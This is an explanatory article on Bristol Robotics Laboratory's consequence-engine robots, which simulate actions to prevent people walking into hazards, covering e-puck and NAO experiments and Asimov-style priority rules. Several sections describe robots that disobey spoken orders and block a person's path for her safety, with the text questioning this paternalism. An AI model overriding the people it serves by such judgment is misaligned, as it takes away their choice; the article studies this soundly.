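# Consequence-engine robots: simulating outcomes to keep people from harm, and the question of paternalism

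## Robots that simulate an action before taking it

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot. Before the robot acts, the simulator predicts how each possible next action would affect the robot and anyone nearby, so that the robot can step in before a person comes to harm. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England have built such robots since 2014, first miniature wheeled ones and then small humanoids. The robots are laboratory demonstrations, and in most of the experiments a second robot, called the proxy human, has stood in for the person.

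Winfield (2014), a roboticist at the laboratory, explained the idea in *Robots with Internal Models* with the example of a robot near a person who is walking toward a hole in the ground. Suppose she has not noticed the hole but the robot's sensors have detected it. The robot has its own errand and can carry straight on, bear left, bear right or stand still. Bearing right takes it into her path, where the two will probably bump into each other. Each action gets one danger score for the robot and another for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a slow collision at 4.

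| Robot's next action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Bear right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

A robot that considered only its own safety would bear left or stand still. Winfield's evaluation rule, which uses these scores to choose an action, puts the person's safety first. If she is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for her. Her scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot bears right and gets in her way.

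The rule has no threshold, so a difference of one point in the person's score outweighs any danger to the robot. If the person will fall in whatever the robot does, her scores are all equal and the robot goes back to protecting itself.

### Inside the simulator

The internal model is the robot's simulation of itself, its surroundings and the people in them. Winfield and Blackmore (2022), in *Experiments in artificial culture*, divide it into a model of the world, a model of the robot, and an exact copy of the program that controls the real robot. Because the program is the same, the simulated robot reacts to a simulated wall as the real one would to a real wall. A tracking system supplies the positions of everything nearby, and the speed and direction of whatever is moving.

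Then the generate-and-test loop starts. The robot's controller lists the possible actions. The simulator runs one of them for a fixed time, records where everyone ended up and whether anything collided, resets the scene to the present moment, and runs the next. After the last run, an evaluator compares the results. In the basic version, which protects only the robot, the evaluator returns a list of safe actions and the controller picks the one that best serves the robot's task. For instance, with a wall to the left and a hole ahead, bearing right and standing still are both safe, and the controller picks bearing right because that brings the robot closer to its goal.

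In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield stressed that the consequence engine runs alongside the robot's controller and only rules actions out. He argued that adding the engine therefore cannot make a robot less safe. If it wrongly forbids a safe action, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be, and if it wrongly allows a dangerous one, the robot does only what it would have done without the engine.

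The argument is incomplete because the two errors can occur together. The engine can forbid the safe action that the controller would have chosen and allow a dangerous one, which the controller then takes as the next best. The argument is weaker still when the robot is also looking after a person. In the hole example, the engine rules out three of the four actions, so the robot must take the fourth, a collision with the person that the controller alone would have avoided. If she was about to turn aside anyway, the engine's false alarm has caused a needless collision.

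The robot has to simulate its options quickly. Winfield and Blackmore report that their engine typically tests 30 actions, simulates each one 10 seconds into the future, and repeats the cycle every half second. It can simulate 300 seconds in that time because the simulated world is simple, with a flat floor and a few moving bodies. Detailed models can be much slower. Winfield cites the simulation of ECCE-Robot, a humanoid with a human-like skeleton, which ran on a workstation at about a quarter of real speed. At that rate, simulating one action for 10 seconds takes about 40 seconds.

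The simulation horizon, meaning how far ahead the robot simulates, involves a similar trade-off. If it is too short, the simulated person never reaches the hole, and if it is too long, the robot gets its result late. In 2014 Winfield treated the right setting as an open question and suggested starting the loop only when something nearby begins to move.

### Where the idea came from

The name "consequence engine" came from a remark by John Holland, an American theorist of adaptive systems. In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (1992) wrote that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its current actions "without actually committing itself to those actions". Holland was writing about more than robots, and his theory of adaptation drew on evolutionary biology and economics as well as computing. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), a survey of his legacy, lists internal models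 and prediction among its recurring themes.

In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett included the same ability in an evolutionary ranking of creatures by how they find out what works. Darwinian creatures have only natural selection, and the individuals with the wrong design die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things and repeat whatever brought a reward, which works unless their first mistake kills them. Popperian creatures try things out in their heads first. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that we let our theories "die in our stead".

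Winfield and Blackmore class a robot with a consequence engine as Popperian in Dennett's scheme, with a reservation. Each kind of creature in the scheme builds on the one before, but their robots skip the Skinnerian stage because they do not learn from reward. Winfield and Blackmore also discuss a gap that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found in the scheme, which is that an internal model is useless without some way to judge the consequences it predicts. Even if a robot perfectly simulates a woman falling into a hole, it has no reason to act until someone has specified that falling is bad.

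*The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (Hesslow, 2012) argues that thinking is simulated interaction with the world. The theory has three parts. The brain can begin an action and stop it before any muscle moves. It can also activate its sensory areas from within, so that imagining a face resembles seeing one. Finally, through association, an unfinished action can evoke the perceptions that would normally have followed it. Those perceptions can prompt another unfinished action, and so on.

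Some of the evidence for Hesslow's theory is striking. People who imagine exercising their legs breathe faster, and their heart rate climbs in proportion to the imagined effort. One patient with damage to both parietal lobes, asked only to imagine moving a hand, moved it without knowing. But Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for the theory's third part, anticipation, which is the part a consequence engine imitates. He also avoids the term "internal model" because he thinks it sounds more explanatory than it is, and he holds that the same circuits handle simulation, perception and movement. The theory inspired the robots but had little influence on their design, which puts an explicit internal model in a separate module.

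Hugo Marques and Owen Holland (no connection with the John Holland above) brought the idea into robotics. Marques, Holland and Newcombe (2008), in *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, defined functional imagination as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would then sense, and gain some practical benefit from doing so. Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008), in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, tried this on CRONOS, a robot with elastic muscle-like actuators and 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). CRONOS is very hard to control, so the team built SIMNOS, a physics simulation of its body and surroundings. The task was to knock down an object on a table. CRONOS tried movements in SIMNOS, evaluated the rendered results with its own sensory system, and physically carried out only a movement that had worked in the simulation.

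CRONOS searched for an action that would succeed, with nobody standing next to the table, whereas a consequence engine searches for actions that do harm and includes other agents in its simulation. One of the steps between them was a 2006 study by Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga, which Winfield credits with perhaps the first demonstration of a robot that avoided unsafe actions by simulating itself together with its environment. Work on the broader approach continues. Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, describes systems that run internal simulations to work out what an object can be used for, and reports that they match deep-learning models while needing less data.

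### Reflexes, control models and ethical governors

Most robots that avoid hitting people do so by reflex, turning or stopping when a sensor detects something close. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) compares this approach with a consequence engine. A robot with the engine had to travel down a corridor where five proxy humans, equipped only with simple obstacle avoidance, moved about at random. It assumed that each would keep its speed and direction unless something got in the way, and it updated its predictions every half second. It travelled slightly farther than a purely reactive robot, but the likelihood of a proxy human coming within its safety radius fell to zero.

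The proxy humans in the corridor were easy to predict because they were not predicting the robot's actions in turn. When two robots with consequence engines approached each other head on, they passed smoothly in four runs out of five. In the remaining run, each expected the other to go straight, so both turned the same way and briefly blocked each other before getting past. A reactive robot has a more basic limitation. It would turn away from the hole and keep clear of the person there, and she would fall in, because it responds only to what is close to it now and cannot take into account where she will be a few seconds later.

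Control engineers use the phrase "internal model" more narrowly, to mean a set of equations for the machine under control that helps a controller cope with uncertainty in how the machine responds. This kind of model includes the surroundings, if at all, only as disturbances that push the machine off course. Winfield's internal model represents the surroundings as separate objects, including people with a heading and a speed.

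Ethical governors are a closer relative. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists Ronald Arkin's 2008 design for governing the use of lethal force by robots, and a 2005 proposal by Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello to build ethical robots on deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. A governor of this type checks an action the robot proposes against written constraints (in Arkin's case, the laws of war) and allows or blocks it. In the hole example, a constraint against colliding with people would block the one helpful move. A programmer could add a duty to rescue, but the robot could apply it only after predicting that the woman is about to fall.

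*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) combines logic with simulation. In its design, an ethical layer of logical rules sits on top of the simulator and selects among the simulated outcomes. The rules therefore apply to what would happen to people, rather than to the action itself as in a pure governor.

Winfield sees a large practical gain in this approach. Safety engineers normally try to list every hazard before a robot goes near people, and he had worked on such a system himself, in which a high-level enforcer stopped the robot from breaking the resulting constraints. He argues that a consequence engine models hazards as it meets them, so it can cope with ones that no designer foresaw, provided that the robot can perceive them and the simulator can represent their effects. He is right about this, but someone must still decide beforehand which outcomes are bad and how to score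 them, such as 10 for a fall and 4 for a bump. This list of bad outcomes is shorter than a list of forbidden actions and easier to apply in new places.

### The inaction clause

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", forbids a robot to hurt people, and also forbids it to stand by while they get hurt. The second law requires robots to obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the first law, and the third requires them to protect themselves unless that conflicts with either of the others. Winfield noticed that his evaluation rule matches the first and third laws remarkably well, though he did not suggest that an ethicist would therefore accept the robot as ethical. The rule has no counterpart to the second law. Adding one would not help the woman at the hole much, because under Asimov's ranking the first law overrides an order to stand aside.

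Under the first half of that law alone, a robot in doubt can nearly always stop. The inaction clause removes that safe option. In the table above, standing still is as bad for the woman as anything else the robot could do. The robot must now keep predicting what everyone within reach is about to do, including people who have no dealings with it. Since it cannot fill in the hole, it can lower her score only by correcting her movements, whether by calling out, blocking her path or bumping into her.

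Asimov saw this problem himself. In his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", people at a research base knowingly work for short periods near low-level radiation, and the robots keep rushing in to pull them out. The base has some robots made without the inaction clause, and the plot is about how dangerous such a robot might be.

Winfield reports a milder remedy in some of the Bristol experiments. The robot could call out "danger!", and if the proxy human answered "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of that individual from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it continue toward the danger. By default, then, the robot treats a person heading for a hole as someone who has not understood the danger. But she may know about the hole and have come to repair it, or she may judge the risk worth taking. Her two-word reply shows that she heard the warning, but not whether she understands how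 deep the hole is or, if she does, whether the robot would be justified in blocking her.

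## The first consequence engine and its rescue experiments

The first robot to carry out the hole rescue was an e-puck, a two-wheeled research robot about the size of a hockey puck. Another e-puck stood in for the person. Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting Bristol from the Humboldt University of Berlin, programmed the rescuer in the first half of 2014 with help from the roboticist Wenguo Liu. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the design and three sets of trials. Researchers still build on this work. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) presents a controller for robot arms and traces its design back to consequence engines. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a mathematical framework for dependable machines, names consequence engines and ethical governors as its closest forerunners.

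### From the tracker to the chosen action

The robot uses five modules to choose an action. An object tracker-localiser and the consequence engine do the tracking and simulating described above. An action evaluator then converts the physical result of each simulation into numbers, such as the danger scores in the hole example. These go to the safety and ethical logic, a separate layer containing the rule about whose danger counts first. Finally, the action-selection part of the robot's ordinary controller picks an action.

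In the hole example, the evaluator produces the table of danger scores, and the logic layer applies the person-first rule to it and selects the collision. Without that layer, the robot could still predict that bearing right would cause a collision and that standing still would leave it unharmed but the person in the hole, but it could not rank the two outcomes.

Keeping the evaluator separate from the logic also makes the design reusable. Winfield pointed out on Robohub that a "bad" consequence can mean one that is unsafe, unethical, or forbidden by a standard such as ISO 13482, which covers the safety of personal care robots. A designer who wants a different meaning of "bad" can replace the logic layer and keep the simulator.

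The engine runs alongside the robot's main control loop. The e-pucks had four built-in behaviours: go straight, drive to a point, stop, and avoid obstacles by using infrared sensors to steer away from anything close. These ran ten times a second, independently of the engine, which finished a cycle only twice a second. A robot without the engine could still drive to its goal and dodge other robots, but it could not predict the results of its actions. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a later account of the same architecture, adds that the engine supplies only estimates, so the controller could in principle choose an action with a worse score. In the experiments it chose the action with the best score.

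### Thirty destinations and a formula

The published example has four actions, but the real robot had about 30. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a hole 60 centimetres square. The team laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over a one-metre square around the hole and the robot's goal. Each point stood for the action of driving there, and some points were inside the hole.

The speed of the simulator, an open-source program called Stage, limited the size of the grid. Stage ran at about 600 times real time, so each half-second cycle allowed 300 simulated seconds (0.5 × 600), enough for at most 30 actions. A grid with the same spacing over the whole arena would have had about 120 points and needed a cycle of roughly two seconds. Halving the simulation horizon would have made room for 60 actions, but the robot would have predicted outcomes only half as far ahead.

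It did not see very far to begin with. In 10 seconds a proxy human covered 0.7 metres and the rescuer at most 1 metre, so the engine could detect a danger only when the hole lay within about 70 centimetres of the proxy human. (The paper prints the speeds as 0.7 and 1.0 metres per second, but these distances fit speeds a tenth as high.)

In each simulated run, the robot also drives to one grid point and keeps to that plan for the full 10 seconds, although the real robot will choose again half a second later. To cover every possible change of plan, the engine would have to simulate 20 successive choices among 30 actions, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* treats following a single branch as a necessary simplification. This does no harm when one person is in danger, but it mattered a great deal when there were two.

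With so many actions to score, the team needed a formula, and it used potential functions. A potential function assigns a value to every point on the floor, and the robot prefers points with higher values. One function rose toward the robot's goal. A second, stronger one was zero until the simulation showed another robot in danger, and then it raised the value of points closer to that robot. The program added the two functions at each grid point, then adjusted the total for the danger that the simulation predicted for each robot. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, which describes a version of the engine rebuilt so that software could check its decisions exhaustively, the e-puck took the action with the highest weighted sum.

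A weighted sum can choose a different action from the if-then rule. Adding the two danger scores for each action in the hole example gives 10 for bearing left, 20 for going straight on, 8 for bearing right and 10 for standing still. Bearing right, which causes the collision, still has the lowest total, but only by two points. If a collision scored 6 for each party instead of 4, its total would be 12. The robot would then stand still or bear left and let the woman fall, while the if-then rule would still choose the collision, because 6 is better for her than 10. The sum would match the rule in that case only if her danger counted for more than one and a half times the robot's.

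The Bristol team chose weights that gave the same answer as the rule, and *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* confirms that this was possible. The corridor experiment described earlier used the same method, with a penalty for unsafe actions that was typically a hundred times the highest score any action could get for progress toward the goal. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the ethical priority depend on the size of a number that an outsider reading the rule would not think to check.

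The second potential function draws the robot toward whoever is in danger. This builds part of the answer into the scoring instead of only ruling actions out, so it is unclear how much of the rescue the robot worked out for itself. Winfield and colleagues note that the function was not strictly necessary but greatly improved the robot's reaction time. This is probably because the engine tries a grid of only 30 destinations. While the robot and the proxy human are still far apart, none of those destinations may cross the human's path, and without the function the scoring would not yet favor approaching.

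Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, regard this kind of initiative as one of the hard practical problems in the field. Most of the systems they surveyed only veto or rank plans that come from elsewhere. The e-puck experiment, by contrast, was meant to divert the robot from its task.

### Alone, and with one proxy human

In the first trial the rescuer was alone. The team placed the robot's start and goal so that the direct route led into the hole. The engine gave a lower score to every action that ended there, and the robot went around the edge to its goal every time.

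The second trial kept the same start and goal and added an e-puck as a proxy human, with no consequence engine and no information about the hole. It drove straight toward the hole and turned only if its infrared sensors picked up something close. In a typical run, the rescuer set off for its goal as before. By 4 seconds its engine had detected the danger and it had changed course. It had intercepted the other robot by 5.6 seconds and reached its goal at 14.8 seconds. The rescuer succeeded in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were.

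The interception worked because the proxy human, also a robot, avoided obstacles. When the rescuer came close, the proxy's sensors detected it and the proxy swerved away from the hole without a collision. In his Cranfield University talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) acknowledged that the score of 4 for a collision actually stood for simple obstacle avoidance. The program did not penalise the rescuer for getting too close, since the robots' own reflexes dealt with that.

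So the trials left out the hardest part of the hole example, hurting someone slightly to spare them something worse. They also depended on a reflex the team had built into the proxy human. A pedestrian looking at her phone might well stop for an obstacle in her path, but she might also step over a robot the size of a hockey puck, or trip on it.

Prediction was also easy, because the engine assumed constant speed and direction, as in the corridor experiment, and the team had programmed the proxy human to move almost exactly that way. Real wheels do not hold a perfect line, but the engine made a new prediction in every cycle, so the error shrank as the two robots drew together.

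The second trial could not produce a false alarm, because every proxy human was heading for the hole and had no way of noticing it. A perfect record under those conditions does not show how often the same robot would cut in front of someone who was about to stop at the edge and look in.

### Two proxy humans at once

After the second trial the team began writing the paper, but felt it needed more than a report that the robot worked, so they added a second proxy human. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and pointed toward it, while the rescuer kept the same start and goal. The team deliberately gave the rescuer no rule for choosing between them. Winfield (2014) reported the exact counts in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper.

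| Outcome | Runs out of 33 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy human rescued | 16 | 48% |
| Both rescued | 3 | 9% |
| Neither rescued | 14 | 42% |

The rescuer saved at least one proxy human in 19 runs, or about 58%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 41% to 73%.

Winfield wrote that in the 14 failed runs there was clearly time to rescue one of the two proxy humans. The videos showed the rescuer starting toward one, then turning almost at once toward the other, which Winfield called dithering. In one failed run, the engine had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds. The rescuer was still undecided at 7.6 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to rescue either. It turned back toward its goal and arrived at 21.2 seconds, about six seconds later than in the typical run of the second trial.

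This happens because the engine keeps no record of what it chose half a second ago and evaluates each action as though the robot would stick to it. In simulation, driving toward either proxy human therefore ends with that one safe. Each prediction is reasonable for a robot that follows through, but the real robot could reverse its choice twice a second, and every reversal used up time that both simulations had assumed it would spend driving.

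Noise sometimes prevented this. The e-pucks never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger before the other. The rescuer then headed for that proxy human and, if its lead was long enough, diverted it before the second danger made the rescuer turn back. The run then resembled the second trial, and in three runs the rescuer still had time to reach the other proxy human. Winfield and colleagues found this surprising, since engineers usually regard noise as a nuisance. The 58% therefore depended heavily on small irregularities in the setup, and a more precisely matched pair of proxy humans would probably have fared worse.

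Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) considered a remedy in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, their slides for a 2015 workshop in Vienna. The robot would remember its first decision and stick to it, but they rejected this as "just as bad". As a general policy it would be, because a robot committed to one person would keep heading for her after she had stopped and would ignore a second person it could still reach.

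In this trial, however, the robot would very likely have done better by sticking to its first choice than by dithering, because it had enough time for one rescue. A compromise also seems possible. The robot could stick to its choice until that person is safe or beyond help and then reassess, which would keep the chance of rescuing both people.

The team left out a tie-breaking rule because they wanted to see what the robot would do in an evenly balanced dilemma, and because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. The second reason is persuasive for any rule that ranks people, such as one that puts children before adults, but less so for a random choice, which ranks nobody. A commenter on Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and keeps to it without hesitation. Without a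 tie-breaking rule, both proxy humans went into the hole in 14 runs.

*Mechanical Conscience* identifies a related limitation, that consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans. It proposes evaluating whole courses of behaviour, with a running total of how far the machine has departed from acceptable conduct. Such a total might reveal that a robot had spent several seconds undoing its own decisions, but it would not by itself break the tie. The Bristol group saw the same dithering when it repeated the trial with humanoid robots.

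### What the laboratory supplied

The virtual hole was a marked area of the floor, and the team gave the rescuer its location. A Vicon motion-capture system, in which cameras track reflective spheres fixed to each robot, measured every robot's position and heading. The rescuer used its own infrared sensors only to avoid obstacles at short range.

The e-puck's small onboard computer could not run the simulator, Stage, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi. The engine and the action selection also ran on the laptop to reduce network traffic. Winfield considered the laptop "logically" inside the robot, which is fair for a proof of principle, since faster hardware can solve this problem. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* suggests that a camera on the robot could replace the tracking system, or that everyone nearby could broadcast their position, though broadcasting suits robots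 better than pedestrians.

A more serious limitation is that the team wrote the arena and its hazard into the simulation beforehand. Winfield and colleagues state that the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. If someone had put a chair in the arena, the simulated robots would have driven through it. Winfield's main practical argument for consequence engines was that they can deal with hazards no designer foresaw, but this one could deal with only a single hazard. The designers had entered its position and drawn the grid of possible actions around it.

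The speeds also favoured the rescuer. At full speed it was about 40% faster than the proxy humans, which moved only about 3.5 centimetres in the half second between engine cycles. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in that time.

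## Humanoid robots that stop a person walking toward danger

In 2015 the Bristol group moved its rescue experiments from e-pucks to NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall that can walk, speak and gesture. Winfield (2015) explained in *Towards ethical robots* that e-pucks were not ideal for studying how people and robots interact. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so Dieter Vanderelst, a postdoctoral researcher on the project, rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch. Vanderelst and Winfield described it in the preprint *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) and revised the account for a journal in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017). In the experiments, one NAO had the ethical layer and another acted as the proxy human.

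Most robot controllers work on three levels. The top level sets goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns each goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the lowest turns each task into movements of the arm and wrist. Vanderelst and Winfield added the ethical layer as a fourth level, which checks proposals from any of the other three before the robot acts. To check a goal, the layer runs a simulated copy of the controller, which breaks the goal into movements, and then evaluates the outcome of those movements.

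They kept the layer separate so that engineers could fit it to different robots, test it on its own, and change its rules for another workplace or user. The layer checks behaviour just before the robot moves, so it can also catch mistakes made elsewhere in the controller. The design included a module for explaining the robot's decisions to the person it had stopped, but the team did not build that part for these experiments.

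### From a glance to a blocked path

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B, either of which the team could designate as dangerous. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the tables and on the robots' helmets, and a desktop computer ran the experiment over WiFi. As in the e-puck trials, the robot did not have to find the danger or the proxy human with its own sensors.

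About once a second, the robot inferred which table the proxy human was heading for. It measured the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each table, and chose the table with the smaller angle. It then assumed that the proxy human would walk there in a straight line.

The e-puck's engine simulated only 10 seconds ahead, but the NAO's simulated the whole walk, however long that took, and could predict danger on the far side of the arena. Vanderelst and Winfield illustrate the value of inferring goals with a woman running down a corridor with a package. Suppose she means to deliver it to room 221, and opening that door is dangerous. Her current movement alone would not reveal the danger, but a robot that infers her destination can stop her before she reaches the door.

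Inferring the proxy human's goal was easy in the arena because there were only two possible destinations. Its program also turned its head toward its goal, so its gaze was a reliable clue.

Next, the robot listed up to five positions that it could walk to, namely the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the proxy human's predicted path. According to the journal version, it discarded any position that it could not reach before the proxy human did. In a trial that the paper shows in detail, this left four. If the proxy human was standing still, the list shrank to the two tables. (The preprint has the robot treat any speed below 0.05 metres per second as standing still, but the proxy human's top speed was only 0.03. The journal version gives a more plausible 0.005.)

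The NAO had only five candidates to the e-puck's 30, but three of them lay directly in the proxy human's way, so it did not need the e-puck's extra formula to draw it there. The journal version also defends the short list by analogy with people, citing Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014), whose model of human reasoning fitted best when it assumed that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at once.

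Every option on the list was a place to stand, so the robot could protect the proxy human only by getting in its way, even though the team had chosen NAOs partly because they could talk and gesture.

The simulator then moved both robots in straight lines at their estimated speeds, once for each candidate position. If they came within half a metre of each other, it stopped them there, because both real robots had a reflex that halted them at that distance. Otherwise, each simulated robot continued to its destination. The result for each candidate was the final position of both robots. A robot could instead look up likely outcomes in a stored list, which Vanderelst and Winfield expected to need less computing. However, a simulation can also give correct predictions for situations that the robot has never met.

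### Scoring where everyone ends up

The robot converted each final position into a safety score, q, between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance from the dangerous table in metres, and e is the constant 2.718 (approximately). The score is 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 metres. A robot that ends up at the table scores 0.08, and one that stops half a metre away scores 0.92, so most of the change happens within that half metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants, 10 and 0.25, arbitrarily and report that other values give qualitatively similar results. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) uses the same formula and constants for an experiment based on a shell game.

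The robot counted the proxy human as safe if its score was above 0.75. That corresponds to a final distance of more than about 0.36 metres, which is 0.25 plus one tenth of the natural logarithm of 3. The preprint's evaluation rule depends on this threshold:

- If the person would end up safe and has given no order, the total for an action is the person's score plus the robot's.
- In all other cases, the total is the person's score alone.

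Unlike the e-puck's rule, this one puts the person's safety first only until the person is safe enough, and then gives the robot's safety equal weight.

Suppose the proxy human is walking toward table A, which is dangerous, while the robot is heading to table B, well away from A. If the robot continues to B, the proxy human reaches A. If the robot instead waits on the proxy human's path 0.3 metres from A, the proxy human stops half a metre short of the robot, 0.8 metres from the danger. If the robot goes to A and gets there first, the proxy human stops 0.5 metres from A.

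| Robot's choice | Person's final distance from danger | Person's score | Robot's score | Total without an order | Total under an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to B | 0 m | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wait 0.3 m from A | 0.8 m | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Go to A | 0.5 m | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Waiting on the path has the highest total with or without an order. The ethical layer overrides the robot's current goal if the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2, and here they differ by 1.54 without an order and 0.92 with one. The robot therefore gives up its errand and blocks the path.

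An order changes how much the robot protects itself. Without one, the robot's own score counts, so going to the dangerous table is rated much worse than waiting nearby. Under an order, even one unrelated to the rescue, the robot's score is left out and the two options are rated almost equal. Apart from orders, the person's wishes do not affect the totals.

The journal version treats orders differently. When the person is safe, it adds to the total if the robot carries out an order and subtracts if the robot disregards one. When the person comes to harm, it uses only the person's safety score. The formula as printed gives the wrong answer in this example. If the robot is ordered to go to B, waiting 0.3 metres from A scores below zero, because the robot is disobeying and the person is safe. Carrying on to B scores 0.08, because the person is harmed and the order no longer counts. The robot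 would go to B and let the person reach the danger. In the experiment that tested this conflict, the real robot blocked the path, so the preprint's rule is a better guide to what it did.

### Four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to check that the robot followed the priorities in Asimov's laws, putting the person's safety above obedience and obedience above its own safety. They ran five trials of each with the same program, changing only the goals, the spoken order and which table was dangerous. The proxy human said "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the other robot used speech recognition to replace its goal with the one it heard.

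| Experiment | Dangerous table | Proxy human | Robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | B | Stands still | B | Went to A instead |
| Obedience | B | Stands still | B, by order | Went to B |
| Human safety | A | Walks to A | B | Blocked the proxy human, then went to B |
| Safety over obedience | A | Walks to A | B, by order | Blocked the proxy human, then went to B |

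The first two experiments differ only in whether the robot is ordered to go to table B, the dangerous one. Without the order, the totals are about 2.00 for table A and 1.08 for table B, so the ethical layer sends the robot to A. With the order, only the proxy human's safety counts, and that is the same wherever the robot goes. The totals tie, so the layer does not intervene and the robot walks to B. In the preprint's design, then, an order removes the robot's own safety from the total but adds no value for obeying.

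In the third experiment, the robot could stop the proxy human only by standing between it and the table, which meant going nearer to the danger than the proxy human did. The robot did this even though its own score was lower as a result. The fourth experiment added an order to go to B, which the robot carried out only after the proxy human had stopped.

In a variant of the fourth experiment, table A was safe and table B was dangerous. The robot now went straight to B as ordered and let the proxy human walk to A. This control showed that the robot disobeyed only when someone needed protecting. It also showed the robot leaving a moving proxy human alone, which the e-puck rescue trial could not show.

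Vanderelst and Winfield report no failures, but they ran few trials. Even if all ten rescues in the third and fourth experiments succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 69% to 100%.

The team also gave the ethical robot more room to intercept by letting it walk at about 0.08 metres per second and the proxy human at only 0.03. The robot could therefore be more than two and a half times as far from a meeting point as the proxy human and still arrive first. If a person were walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second toward a point 2 metres away, the same robot would have to be within about 11 centimetres of that point to arrive first.

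The proxy human's reflexes also helped. It halted whenever another robot came within half a metre, and the simulator assumed that it would. It was also programmed to stop half a metre short of its goal. The robot's own formula gives a score of 0.92 at half a metre from the danger, so by that measure the proxy would have ended up safe even without a rescue. It was in danger only in the simulator, which predicted that it would walk all the way to the table. The experiments still show how the robot made its choices, since it acted on its predictions, but they cannot show that a rescue made anyone safer.

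In the first NAO trials, the proxy human "simply halts" once blocked, as Winfield put it. The robot's engine then predicted no danger, and the robot went back to its errand. A real person might wait for the robot to leave and then walk on. The robot would presumably notice her moving and come back if it could still reach her in time, but the experiments did not test this.

The fourth experiment comes closest in the series to a conflict between a person's instructions and her safety, but the order concerned only an errand. The robot understood two sentences, and neither meant "let me past". Few people would object to a robot that puts off an errand to help someone, but more would probably object to one that refuses to step aside when asked. The evaluation rule would treat both cases the same way, because an order never changes the person's safety score.

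### Whether the design could leave the laboratory

Vanderelst and Winfield used Asimov's laws only as an ethical code for testing and did not expect them to suit many practical applications, if any. The machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson had rejected the laws because they can conflict. For medical robots, they instead proposed four duties whose ranking could change from case to case: respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and distribute resources justly. Vanderelst and Winfield replied that a flexible ranking would settle conflicts between Asimov's laws just as well.

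The reply is fair about conflicts, but it omits a difference in content. The Andersons' list includes respect for the patient's choices as a duty in itself. Under Asimov's laws, a person's choices count only when she gives them as orders, and her safety always overrides those orders.

Vanderelst and Winfield borrowed one of the Andersons' cases to show that the ethical layer could be useful outside the laboratory. In this case, a robot reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot should accept her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set threshold. The ethical layer could apply this rule because the rule depends only on predicted outcomes, which a health worker or a database could supply.

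The example supports their claim that the layer can work with rules other than Asimov's. It is weaker support for the consequence engine, since the robot would not need to simulate anything, only compare two numbers from a health worker with a threshold. It also would not need to predict what a moving person will do or get there in time, which are the hard parts of the rescue.

No such robot is in use. Winfield said in 2025 that there were no real-world ethical robots and seemed unlikely to be any for some years. Researchers still use the rescue as a test case. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a robot intercepts someone heading for danger, and again uses Asimov's laws as the test code, "despite their obvious shortcomings".

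### Two people and an unplanned preference

In the preprint's last test, one proxy human walked to table A and another to table B, and both tables were dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield did not change the ethical layer. The robot added the two proxy humans' safety scores and looked for the position with the highest sum.

The researchers thought that a reasonable robot would first save whoever was closer to danger and then try to save the other. When they made one proxy human walk as fast as the robot and the other more slowly, the robot went to the slower one, whichever of the two it was.

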